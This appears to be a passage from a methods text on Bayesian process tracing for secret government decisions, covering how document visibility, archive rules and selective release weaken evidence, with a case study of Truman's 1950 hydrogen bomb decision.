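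The example is a fair warning, but the plot's high probability comes mostly from two inputs. The first is the equal priors, which make a plot between two men with no known connection as likely at the outset as a lone killer. If the plot starts out one-tenth as likely as either lone killer, its final probability falls to 54 per cent. The second is the voicemail, the only evidence that distinguishes the plot from Adam acting alone. In the working notes, Zaks doubts the 0.60 probability assigned to the voicemail under the plot, since leaving a recorded message is careless for an accomplice too. Changing that figure to 0.10 while keeping equal priors lowers the plot's final probability to 66 per cent. The list of suspects also leaves out everyone else in Los Angeles.

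Writing the numbers down makes these faults easy to find, but the calculation alone did not reveal them. Someone had to notice that the 92 per cent was absurd and go back to the inputs. Readers can use common sense to do this for a murder, but they may have no independent sense of what is absurd for a secret decision about AI. Zaks adds that journals usually send such work to experts on the subject, who may not know the method well enough to spot a bad number.

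Nobody in this exchange denies that the numbers are partly arbitrary. Fairfield and Charman wrote in 2017 that quantification may disguise ambiguity "with false precision", and that a day or two of training had not been enough for their students to apply the method successfully. They thought it was mainly useful for teaching and for finding the source of a disagreement, and they warned against relying on it when the evidence points in different directions, because small changes in the inputs can then reverse the result. Zaks's objection therefore holds against published probabilities that rest on a single set of guesses, but it is weaker against the reasoning behind them.

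Reporting a range can help, though Fairfield and Charman point out that someone still has to choose its endpoints. In the AI example, the figure most open to challenge is the 0.02 probability of a candid memo under the domestic-interest explanation. If the probability that officials who serve a lobby write such a memo is 0.05, finding both documents makes the racing explanation 86 per cent likely instead of 94. If it is 0.10, the racing explanation is 76 per cent likely. A critic who knows how officials in that government write to one another could say which figure is closest.

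## What can be inferred while the files are closed

If a researcher can show that officials never wrote a threat assessment, the odds on the racing explanation fall to an eighth of their previous value. Failing to find an assessment among the papers behind a recent AI decision is much weaker evidence, because the assessment may exist but be secret. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) examines when a failure to find evidence for a claim is evidence against it. For government secrets, that depends mostly on how likely the researcher was to see the document if it existed.

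### Visibility

Let *p* now stand for the probability that a document exists if a given explanation is true, and let *v* stand for its visibility, the chance that a researcher would see it if it existed. If the explanation is true, the researcher sees the document with probability *pv* and fails to see it with probability 1 − *pv*.

The threat assessment has a *p* of 0.95 under racing and 0.60 under the domestic-interest explanation. With every file open, *v* is 1, and the probabilities of not seeing the assessment are 0.05 and 0.40, which gives the familiar ratio of 0.125. If *v* is 0.05, the probabilities are 1 − 0.0475 = 0.9525 and 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, and the ratio is 0.98. A researcher who started from even odds and did not see the assessment would give racing a probability of 11 per cent in the first case and 49.5 per cent in the second, so the hoop test has almost no force when visibility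 is this low.

The table shows the ratio for racing over domestic interest when a search finds nothing, for three kinds of document. It uses the same invented probabilities as before.

| Visibility | Threat assessment (hoop) | Candid memo (smoking gun) | Full transcript (doubly decisive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.125 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
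| 5% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A hoop test loses most of its strength when only a small share of the files is closed. Closing a tenth of them raises the value for the threat assessment from 0.125 to 0.32, so the test needs an archive that is almost completely open.

When a document does turn up, *v* cancels out of the ratio if it is the same under both explanations, so the memo still favours racing by 10 to 1. Secrecy therefore turns the transcript from a doubly decisive test into a smoking-gun test. It also makes such finds rare, so at 5 per cent visibility the chance of seeing the memo is 1 in 100 even if racing is correct.

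A document is visible to a researcher only if somebody keeps it, an agency releases it and the researcher finds it. If the chances of these steps are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, visibility is 9 per cent. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte, 2021) recommends working out how the people involved decided whether to leave traces of their actions and reasons. In AI policy, some of the relevant evidence will be secret from the start. According to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, an American executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for classified benchmarking of AI models. The published text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers to "global AI dominance", but the public cannot read the test results that might show how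 much reason officials had to worry.

Sometimes a researcher can establish that a document exists without reading it. When someone sues for records under the Freedom of Information Act, the court usually makes the agency list what it is withholding, with dates and authors. That list may be enough for a hoop test, which depends on whether officials had an assessment before they decided. An agency can avoid listing a record by refusing to confirm or deny that it exists, and that refusal is not evidence either way.

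### Records that nobody kept

Opening the archives will not recover papers that officials have thrown away. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes the papers of presidents and their staff public property. *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions by custom bind the executive branch, declared the Act unconstitutional on 1 April 2026. The White House Counsel then told staff to save text messages about official business on personal devices only if they were the sole record of an official action or otherwise "unique", according to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). CREW, a watchdog group, was a party to the lawsuit that followed. On 20 May a federal judge ordered officials to keep preserving such messages,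 including those on Signal, while the case continued.

The administration appealed. Its lawyers argued that keeping all these records burdens the White House and could discourage advisers from talking honestly to the president, as NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) reported on the day of the October hearing. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* described judges pressing the government's lawyer on where the president's authority over work documents would end.

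If officials keep only 60 per cent of the relevant papers, visibility can never rise above 0.6. Even after every surviving file is open, a missing threat assessment will have a ratio of at least 0.67, which makes it only straw-in-the-wind evidence. The Counsel's memo also encouraged staff to write up their text messages in emails or memos instead of saving them. Such a write-up might report the decision accurately but omit the doubts that a researcher needs to see to tell whether officials accepted reduced safety out of fear.

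The administration's point about honesty has some merit, because advisers who expect historians to read everything may write less candidly. Strict preservation would then raise *v* and lower *p*, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Selective release

Officials often choose what the public sees, and their reasons may depend on which explanation is true. If they do, visibility (*v*) needs a separate value for each explanation. The ratio for a document that appears is then *p* × *v* under racing divided by *p* × *v* under domestic interest.

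A government might declassify an assessment which concludes that its rival is close behind. If racing is the right explanation for the policy, officials might hesitate to release the assessment, since the rival would learn what their spies know. If the policy really serves a lobby, the assessment is the best justification they have. This example assumes that they release it with probability 0.40 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. Multiplying by the probability that such an assessment exists, the chance of seeing it is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 under racing and 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 under domestic interest. The ratio is 1.06, so a reader who sees the assessment learns almost nothing about why the government acted.

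Selective leaking can weaken even stronger documents as evidence. The candid memo favours racing by 10 to 1 if it turns up by accident. But if officials would leak it with probability 0.05 when racing is true and 0.50 when they need cover for a favour to industry, the chance of seeing it is 0.01 in both cases. The ratio then falls to 1, and the memo no longer favours either explanation.

Choosing among many papers has a similar effect. Suppose an agency produces ten independent assessments of a rival, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being alarming if the threat is real and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. One alarming assessment picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 3. But if the agency publishes only the most alarming of the ten, it would have an alarming assessment to publish 89 per cent of the time if there were no threat and almost always if there were, so the ratio falls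 to about 1.1.

The same reasoning applies to speeches and interviews, where an estimate of how likely a statement is under each explanation has to account for the speaker's reasons for making it. A minister who wants a bigger budget will describe the rival's progress in much the same words whether or not the minister actually fears it.

American rules give officials wide discretion to make this kind of choice. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) confirms that Executive Order 13526 still governed classification in August 2025. Under that order, officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law or to prevent embarrassment. But they may release information that still qualifies for secrecy if they judge that the public interest outweighs the damage, and nobody can sue to make them do so. Congress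 can also order a release by statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) explains, and the President can declassify information.

Because early release is possible, a paper's absence can sometimes be evidence. If a government is under attack over a policy and has a paper that would vindicate it, the visibility of that paper might be 50 per cent instead of 5. Its absence would then have a ratio of 0.75 for the threat assessment, which is modest evidence against the official story. Before making this argument, a researcher would have to rule out good reasons for keeping the paper closed, such as an informant's safety.

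### When the files could open

The table applies the main rules to decisions made between 2022 and 2026. The dates are the earliest the normal timetable allows, and most papers will probably open later.

| Route | Normal period | Decision of 2022 | Decision of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US automatic declassification | 31 December of the 25th year after the document's date | End of 2047 | End of 2051 |
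| *Foreign Relations of the United States* | 30 years | 2052 | 2056 |
| US presidential records | 5 years after the presidency ends, 12 for some categories | January 2030 or 2037 | January 2034 or 2041 |
| US Freedom of Information Act | On request, with exemptions | Any time | Any time |
| Chinese state archives | 25 years in general | 2047 | 2051 |

Automatic declassification has nine exemptions, covering, for example, intelligence sources, codes, current war plans and serious harm to foreign relations. Exempt papers can stay closed for 50 years and in some cases 75. If officials treat a set of papers as one file, the 25 years run from the newest paper in it, so a file begun in 2022 whose newest paper is from 2026 would open at the end of 2051. Agencies can also delay declassification by up to five years for media that are difficult or costly to review.

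*Foreign Relations of the United States* is the State Department's published selection of documents on major decisions. It is usually the most convenient source for a process tracer because its editors draw on files from across the government. By law, volumes should appear within 30 years of the events they cover, but the State Department's *Report to Congress on The Foreign Relations of the United States* (2026) says that meeting this deadline remains a challenge. Of the 46 volumes in declassification review, 25 had been there for five years or more. The first of 33 planned volumes on the presidency of George H. W. Bush came out in 2025, 34 years after Bush signed the arms treaty that it documents. Chapters on Western Europe under President Carter appeared the same year, 45 years after the end of the period they cover. With similar delays, volumes on the decisions of 2022 to 2026 would appear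 between 2056 and 2071. The report lists special discretionary declassification projects as one cause of delay, because these projects, which politicians choose, compete for the same reviewers.

Presidential records are due to open sooner. The public can ask for President Biden's from January 2030 and, if Trump's term ends on schedule, for those of the second Trump administration from January 2034. But a president can close some categories, including confidential advice from advisers, for 12 years. Former and sitting presidents can claim privilege even after that, and classified papers still need declassifying. These dates hold only if the Presidential Records Act survives in court. The records matter most for finding out whether a government tried to learn if its rival would hold back. John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, told NPR that a written document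 is often the only record of what a foreign leader said to the president.

A request under the Freedom of Information Act can produce papers within months or years, but the exemptions cover the records that process tracing most needs. Agencies can withhold classified information, confidential business information and, for 25 years, records of their own deliberations before a decision. The Act does not cover the National Security Council's staff. Officials may even classify a document after someone has requested it, if it meets the usual standards and senior officials take part in the decision.

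The handling of records on the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggests how these rules work on a subject people care about. In 2022 Congress directed the intelligence agencies to declassify information about the attacks, and the commission that investigated them had wanted its records opened. Yet the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists two sets of records that were still classified more than two decades later: a 7,000-word summary of intelligence given to the president before the attacks, and seventeen transcripts of interviews with the president, the vice president, senior officials and experts.

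China's Archives Law, as revised in 2020, generally opens files after 25 years, down from 30, but archivists can keep papers closed for longer if they touch on national security or other major state interests. Access has been less predictable in practice. The Foreign Ministry opened many files from the 1950s and early 1960s to researchers in the 2000s, then withdrew most of them around 2012 and 2013. The Communist Party's central archive, where the papers of its top leaders would be, has never been routinely open to researchers. A researcher studying Chinese decisions on AI should probably expect to see almost none of the internal records for the foreseeable future.

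American officials who lose an argument often talk to reporters, and some of their papers eventually become public. Both are rare in China. Anyone who compares the two records without allowing for this difference is likely to conclude that the American government was divided and the Chinese leadership was united, even if both were equally divided.

### What can stand in for the files

Until the archives open, researchers have to use records that people produced for other purposes. The table ranks seven types of record by how hard it would be for their producers to slant them to fit a story about foreign rivalry, starting with the hardest. The order is a judgement, and individual documents will be exceptions.

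| Source | Who produces it | What they tend to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement records | Agencies and contractors | Secret purchases, and the reason for any purchase |
| Budgets | Finance officials and legislators | Secret programmes, and old projects under new names |
| Lobbying disclosures | Firms and hired lobbyists | Whom they met and what they asked for |
| Court filings | Litigants and their lawyers | Whatever would hurt their case |
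| Interviews | Current and former officials | Their own mistakes, and anything classified |
| Leaks | Usually someone inside with an argument to win | The rest of the file, and who leaked it |
| Memoirs | Former officials, often after a government review | Arguments they lost or now regret |

The sources that are hardest to alter to suit a later story reveal the least about motives. A contract shows that an agency bought computer chips on a certain date, but not whether the buyer was afraid of China. Budgets are useful mainly because they take so long to prepare. If an agency asked for the money before the rival's breakthrough, the breakthrough did not cause the request, although fear of a future breakthrough still might have.

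Lobbying disclosures are directly relevant to whether a policy was shaped by the domestic groups that benefit from it. In the United States, lobbyists report every quarter on their income or spending, the issues they worked on and the agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the officials or say what position they took. A jump in a firm's spending shortly before a policy changes is consistent with influence, but the firm might instead have heard that a change was coming and hired lobbyists to soften it.

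In court filings, sworn testimony and internal emails attached as exhibits are better evidence than the allegations in the complaint, because lying to a court is risky and the emails are older than the lawsuit. For example, the complaint that the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) filed with CREW over presidential records alleges that the President and the White House Counsel's Office first decided that the Act was unconstitutional and then asked the Justice Department for an opinion to that effect. Anyone can check the date of the opinion, but the claim that the conclusion came before the legal analysis is the plaintiffs' account, and it helps their case.

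Interviews are the most flexible source, since the researcher can ask about the missing step directly. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo suggest that process-tracing interviews follow the order of the supposed causal chain and include questions explicitly about rival explanations. For an AI decision, asking which options went to the president, and who wrote them, would probably be more useful than asking why the president acted, because most officials have a prepared answer to that question. People who opposed the policy are also worth interviewing, though they may exaggerate how clearly they saw its faults.

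Leaks and memoirs come last because leakers and memoirists have the most control over what readers see. A leaker usually picks one document out of hundreds. An American official who held a security clearance normally has to submit a memoir for review before publication, so the government can also influence what it contains. Both kinds of source can still include admissions that hurt the person making them, and one such admission might be stronger evidence than many contracts.

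Agreement between two sources is most persuasive when the people who produced them had reasons to distort the record in different directions. If procurement dates and a disappointed official's account both put the decision before a lobbying campaign began, it is hard to think of one motive that would have distorted both.

Together, these substitutes provide some evidence on whether the rival's advances came first and whether policy followed domestic interests. They provide much less on whether officials would have stopped if the rival had, because any written record of those deliberations would be in classified papers. While those papers are closed, researchers can sometimes distinguish rivalry from lobbying but will seldom be able to distinguish racing from assurance.

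### Recent events

Recent policies would be hard to explain even if the archives were open. Their outcomes may still change. An author writing about the presidential records dispute in early April 2026 would have explained how the White House freed itself from the Act, but by the end of May would have had to explain why a court had stopped the White House. AI policies can reverse as quickly. If the government lifts a ban after a year, a researcher who explained the ban may have explained a bargaining move. Testing whether policy tightens and loosens with the rival's progress also requires several rounds of both, and a two-year-old policy may have had only one.

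Participants also have careers to protect, so all of them have reason to describe the decision in a way their next employer will like. Some are still in office, others have joined AI companies or the firms that advise them, and many hope to serve again when their party returns to power. They will probably speak more frankly in twenty years, though by then they will remember less of what happened.

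Finally, early accounts tend to copy one another. One background briefing can lead to a dozen news articles, which think-tank papers and encyclopedia entries then draw on. Accounts may also draw on automated summaries. AGORA marks its summary of the June 2026 order as machine-generated and awaiting review, and an article that relied on it would be no better evidence than the summary. A researcher can correct for this copying by tracing each account back to the person who was in the room and counting everything from that person as one source.

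### Predictions, ranges and access to data

Researchers can write down predictions now, which is the simplest way to limit their own freedom to reinterpret the files later. A useful prediction specifies the document, where it should be, its probability under each explanation and what would count as finding it. For example, a researcher might predict that the options paper for a certain AI decision recommends stopping if intelligence confirmed that the rival had stopped, with or without a treaty, and give this a probability of 0.50 under assurance and 0.05 under racing. If the paper is opened and contains that recommendation, the odds on assurance over racing rise tenfold. If the complete paper is opened and does not contain it, the odds fall by about half.

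The entry should also estimate visibility for each date on which files might open. Otherwise, a supporter of the losing explanation can always say that the decisive paper has not been released, and an opponent can treat an ordinary delay as a failed prediction. The first requests for Biden's records in January 2030 would be a natural early check. Later checks could come in stages, because the State Department has begun to publish *Foreign Relations* chapter by chapter.

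Whoever writes these predictions already knows what the government decided and has read the public accounts, so the predictions only constrain how researchers interpret papers that nobody outside government has seen. It would be better for people who favour different models to write the predictions together, because each would notice when another's was too vague to be proved wrong.

Researchers have to guess visibility as well as the probabilities that Fairfield and Charman already found hard to estimate precisely, so they should report it as a range too. For the missing threat assessment, any visibility between 2 and 30 per cent gives a ratio between 0.99 and 0.87, so its absence is weak evidence throughout that range. For the leaked memo, the range is too wide to be useful, and reporting the point at which the conclusion changes is more informative. The memo stops favouring racing once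 officials would be ten times as likely to leak it under the domestic-interest explanation as under racing. A reader who knows that government can judge whether such a difference is plausible.

Other scholars can check these judgements only if they can see the material. Since 2012, the American Political Science Association has asked researchers in its ethics guide to give access to the evidence behind their claims and explain how they collected and interpreted it. Annotation for Transparent Inquiry, a tool developed with the Qualitative Data Repository at Syracuse University, lets an author attach a source excerpt and an explanatory note to a particular sentence. Confidential interviews are harder to share because an official who talked about classified matters could lose their job or face prosecution. An author can still record officials' memories while they are fresh and deposit the transcripts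 under seal until an agreed date.

For secret decisions, the most useful thing a researcher can publish may be a record of the search that lists which files they requested, which ones agencies refused, who declined an interview and which archives they never tried. Without this record, readers can't estimate how much of the evidence the researcher could have seen, and "no evidence was found" could describe either a thorough search of open files or a brief search online.

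## The American hydrogen bomb decision of 1950, before and after the archives opened

On 31 January 1950 President Harry Truman announced that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb, although nobody yet knew how to make one work. An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which officials called the "Super", would use an atomic bomb to fuse light ones, and its builders could make it more powerful by adding cheap fuel. Historians can now read most of the American papers behind the decision and some Soviet papers, so they can check how wrong someone who had only the early evidence would have been.

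### Four months of secret argument

On 23 September 1949 Truman told the public that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. American scientists had been working on the hydrogen bomb for years, but slowly. The historian Barton Bernstein notes in the Foreign Service Journal (1983) that at that pace they would not have known whether it was feasible until the late 1950s. The Soviet test raised the question of whether to speed up the work.

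On 5 October, Lewis Strauss called for an effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, as large, if necessary, as the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez also campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's joint committee on atomic energy. Strauss learned from one of Truman's aides that the President had not known about the hydrogen bomb and now wanted Strauss to bring him the issue quickly.

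The commission consulted its scientific advisers, and eight of the nine met at the end of October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing the weapon within five years at better than even, but no member would endorse a high-priority programme. The same report recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use, so the members were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

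The eight disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex opposing ever building the weapon, whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that if the Soviets built and used one, the United States could do comparable damage in return with atomic bombs. They also hoped American restraint would set an example.

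The Nobel-winning physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex. They thought the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that the pledge could work without inspectors because a country close to having the bomb would need to test it, and the United States could very probably detect the test from a distance, as it had just done with the Soviet atomic test. If a country broke the pledge, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs.

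The commissioners voted three to two against development, and their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum setting out everyone's views. Truman then asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Meanwhile McMahon wrote the President a 5,000-word letter in favour of an all-out programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not prevent others from developing it.

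On 31 January the three advisers took Truman their recommendation to go ahead, and he approved it in a seven-minute meeting. *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (NonPro Archive, 2023) summarises his letter to Lilienthal that day, in which he ordered the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and asked that officials release no further information. On 10 March he secretly ordered preparations to produce the weapon.

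### What the public could see in 1950

In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said his reason was a duty to defend the country "against any possible aggressor". He added that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. A president could have said this under the racing model, the assurance model or deadlock, or if he was only satisfying Congress and the laboratories. The statement is therefore not even straw-in-the-wind evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

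The surrounding news was more likely to mislead, since a newspaper reader could reasonably have concluded from it that Truman gave way to pressure. Senator Tom Connally, chairman of the foreign relations committee, had called for the bomb two days before the announcement, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. Time described a crowd looking over Truman's shoulder, most of whom wanted him to build it. The Oregon Statesman's *U.S. Scientists Work On a Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) reported that Congress's joint committee urged "utmost speed".

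In the same week, the British authorities arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed nuclear secrets to Moscow, and his case looked like another cause of Truman's decision. Fuchs had confessed four days before the announcement, but McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, concluded in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the news came too late to influence Truman.

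The most serious gap in the public record concerned the alternatives. Readers in 1950 could not have known that all eight advisers at the October meeting had opposed a crash programme, or that two of them had proposed a mutual pledge. Truman also made a change of policy sound like no change by saying that work would "continue". A researcher who initially gave racing, assurance, deadlock and domestic interest a probability of 25 per cent each would have found no public evidence to justify moving far from those figures.

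### What the American papers changed

The papers confirm that Soviet progress came first and that officials responded to it. The strongest evidence is the timing. Teller had wanted an energetic programme for years and, as Bernstein writes, had despaired of getting one from the commission. He and his allies got it about five months after the Soviet test. Their enthusiasm predated the test, so it alone cannot explain why the policy changed when it did.

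Officials also expected American work on the bomb to speed up Soviet work, and accepted this out of fear. The clearest example is Paul Nitze, who was about to become head of policy planning at the State Department. R. Gordon Arneson, Acheson's adviser on atomic energy, set out Nitze's argument in the Foreign Service Journal (1969). Nitze thought the world would probably be better off if the weapon turned out to be impossible, and that American work would probably speed up Soviet work. But he argued that the United States could not let the Soviets get ahead, so it should find out whether the bomb was feasible. Deadlock is a poor description of Nitze's view, because someone who preferred a world in which both sides had the weapon would not have thought the world better off if it were impossible. Arneson supported the decision and was writing twenty years later, but a supporter had little reason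 to invent the admission that the American programme would probably accelerate the Soviet one.

The Joint Chiefs are harder to classify. Some of the benefits they listed did not depend on what the Soviets did. The weapon might deter war, would give American planners more flexibility, and could replace a larger number of atomic bombs. They judged that these considerations "decisively outweigh" the moral objections. Their position looks more like deadlock than reluctant racing. The six scientists of the majority would have held back whatever the Soviets did, as in the harmony model. Fermi and Rabi would have held back if the Soviets did too, as in the assurance model. Because the Americans did not share one order of preference, the explanation has to rest on the preferences of Truman and the advisers he listened to.

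The evidence for domestic interest became much weaker once the files opened. The commission would have run the new programme, yet most of its members voted against it. Johnson was torn between building the bomb and following his instructions to cut military spending, and the Defense Department was late in studying what the weapon would be for. Bernstein concludes that Truman had decided before the deliberations began and that outside pressure was not decisive. Bundy gives politics a larger role, though mostly in the timing. McMahon hinted at trouble in Congress if the President refused. When newspapers began to report the issue in mid-January, Truman asked Acheson to hurry so that he could decide before the debate spread. Rivalry seems to explain Truman's choice, though domestic politics helps explain why he made it in January.

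### The pledge and the seven-minute meeting

The two remaining questions on the test sheet are whether anyone tried to learn if the Soviets would hold back, and why mutual restraint dropped out of consideration. No American official raised the matter with a Soviet counterpart. Bundy considers this the central failure. In his view, the United States could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests, which would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil and would still have allowed theoretical research. He argues that nobody presented Truman with that option.

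That is true of a worked-out test ban, but the basic idea did reach Truman. In a memorandum that Lilienthal sent to the White House (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*), the commissioners told him that two members of the advisory committee would renounce the weapon only if the Soviet Union gave the same pledge. The memorandum also lists, as agreed technical points, that probably only building a bomb could show whether it worked and that the United States should be able to detect a first Soviet test. It therefore contained all the parts of a test ban, several pages apart, but nobody combined them. Bernstein partly blames Fermi and Rabi, because they never explained why detection was "highly probable", though Bundy found no record that anyone asked them.

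The same memorandum contains a second proposal, from Strauss and Gordon Dean, the two commissioners who favoured the bomb. They recommended approaching Moscow through secret diplomatic channels about controls on weapons of mass destruction, and developing the hydrogen bomb if that failed. This might have been a real attempt to find out whether the Soviets would stop, but Dean thought agreement unlikely and planned to publish a white paper blaming Moscow if it refused. Strauss told Truman, in Atomic Archive's *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation, and that the United States should have the most powerful weapons available until disarmament was universal.

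George Kennan, the State Department's leading expert on Russia, told Acheson in December that he thought Moscow might hold back if Washington did, but Acheson rejected the argument. Acheson had also listened at length to Conant and Oppenheimer but could not see why American restraint should lead to Soviet restraint. In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1989), Arneson said that Acheson and his three closest advisers on the subject "all were of a mind that there really wasn't any choice".

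Arneson's summary paper for the three advisers gives the most useful clue to how much assurance would have mattered. It warned that international negotiations would probably take at least a year and a half to two years, and that delaying the American programme for that long without "adequate assurance" of a similar Soviet delay would make the Soviets more likely to get the weapon first. It objected to delaying when nobody could verify that the Soviets were delaying too. Officials in the assurance model would reason this way, but so would officials in the racing model who were willing to sign an enforceable treaty. The paper does not show what American officials would have done if they had good evidence that the Soviets had stopped of their own accord.

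Truman's reported words at the final meeting are weak evidence for assurance over racing. He is supposed to have asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when everyone nodded, to have said, "In that case, we have no choice." Taken literally, this implies that he might have held back had the Russians been unable to build one, whereas a president in the racing model would have gone ahead in either case. But Truman asked whether they could build it, not whether they would. He had also told aides by 19 January that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense", so the question may have been a way of ending the discussion. The inference also depends on the exact wording of one sentence from a seven-minute meeting. The quotation comes from Arneson, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards, and both men favoured the decision.

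Suppose, as a rough judgement, that the American papers as a whole are equally likely under racing and assurance, a third as likely under deadlock and a tenth as likely under domestic interest. If each explanation starts at 25 per cent, racing and assurance each rise to 41 per cent, deadlock falls to 14 and domestic interest to 4. A critic who thought the papers half as likely under domestic interest as under racing would put domestic interest at 18 per cent, still well below racing and assurance. With the files open, historians can say with some confidence that fear of the Soviet Union drove the decision, but they still cannot say whether reassurance would have changed it.

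### Whether there was a missed chance

The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, reopened the dispute in the 1970s. According to the introduction to his *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the advisers' opposition now appeared to have been basically correct. After comparing the tests on both sides, York concluded that the United States could have done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still have matched the Soviet programme in time, protected meanwhile by its much larger stock of atomic bombs. Strauss had claimed that such a delay would have put the country at the mercy of the Soviet Union.

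Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought no president could have survived politically if he had renounced the bomb and the Soviets had then tested one. Bundy saw the test ban as the missed chance. It depended on Soviet agreement, whereas York's argument for waiting did not. Bundy argued that the chance existed only until the first test, after which there would be a weapon to give up, and that nobody explored it, though he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, made the same argument to Acheson in 1952, when the test was months away and the programme had too much momentum to stop.

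When Bundy wrote in 1982, he had almost no Soviet evidence beyond official accounts, which gave no sign of hesitation. Better sources appeared in the 1990s. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and newly available documents. It shows that organised work on a hydrogen bomb was under way by 1948, so the Soviet programme did not begin as a response to Truman's decision in 1950. In 1948 the physicist Igor Tamm formed a group in Moscow that included Andrei Sakharov, who before the end of that year proposed the layered design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953.

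Truman's decision may still have affected the pace of the Soviet programme. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after he announced it, the Soviet government ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb. The timing fits Nitze's prediction that American work would speed up Soviet work. But the Soviet programme may have been ready to expand anyway, since its scientists had finished their first atomic bomb six months earlier.

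Sakharov addressed the missed chance in his *Memoirs* (1990). He believed that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, understood the weapon's potential and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or as a sign of stupidity or weakness, and pressed on either way. Sakharov was 28 when Truman made his announcement and had no part in Stalin's decisions, so this is his informed judgement, not a report of what the two men said. It deserves weight because he later dealt with Beria in person and because, as a dissident and Nobel Peace Prize winner, he had no obvious wish to excuse either side's bomb.

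Sakharov's two possibilities also fit different models. A leader who saw restraint as weakness to exploit fits the racing model or deadlock. A leader who saw it as a trick might have preferred mutual restraint but not believed it was real, which fits the assurance model with very little trust. Sakharov's testimony counts against the majority of the advisory committee, who hoped to lead by example, and against Kennan, who later conceded that he might have been wrong. It bears less directly on Fermi and Rabi's proposal, because outsiders could have checked the pledge by watching for explosions, so neither side would have had to believe the other.

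Neither annex considered a practical objection to their plan. The Soviets were much less well equipped to detect American tests than the United States was to detect Soviet ones. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague once collected fresh snow to look for traces of an American thermonuclear test, and that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Under a ban, Stalin would have had to rely on methods his scientists had not yet mastered. The chance of agreement was probably small, but it is impossible to say how small, because nobody asked him and he left little record of how he would have answered.

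### The same decision at three dates

The table gives the scores for the American decision at each stage, along with the separate question of Soviet restraint.

| Explanation or claim | Public record, 1950 | American papers, by 1977 | Soviet sources, by 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 25% | 41% | 41% |
| Assurance | 25% | 41% | 41% |
| Deadlock | 25% | 14% | 14% |
| Domestic interest | 25% | 4% | 4% |
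| Moscow would have matched American restraint | No evidence | Possible | Unlikely |

The Soviet sources do not change the first four rows because Truman and his advisers knew nothing of what those sources contain. American officials had assumed that the Russians were going ahead. They turned out to be right, which does not show why they acted but does show that an American government with assurance preferences would have had good reason for its doubts.

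The belief that the Soviet test prompted the decision survived every archival release, but the American papers overturned the impression that Congress and the press had forced Truman to act. Those papers also revealed the Fermi–Rabi proposal, which gave rise to the idea that the United States had missed a chance for mutual restraint. That idea became less plausible when Soviet sources opened. A researcher who stopped in 1982 would have understood Washington's decision correctly but been too hopeful about how Moscow would have responded to restraint.

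The evidence came out slowly and in an uneven order.

| What became public | Year | Years after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony and extracts from the committee's report | 1954 | 4 |
| Lilienthal's journals | 1964 | 14 |
| Acheson's memoirs, the official history and Arneson's paper | 1969 | 19 |
| Nearly all of the committee's report | 1974 | 24 |
| State Department volumes for 1949 and 1950 | 1976–77 | 26–27 |
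| Sakharov's memoirs | 1990 | 40 |
| Holloway's history | 1994 | 44 |

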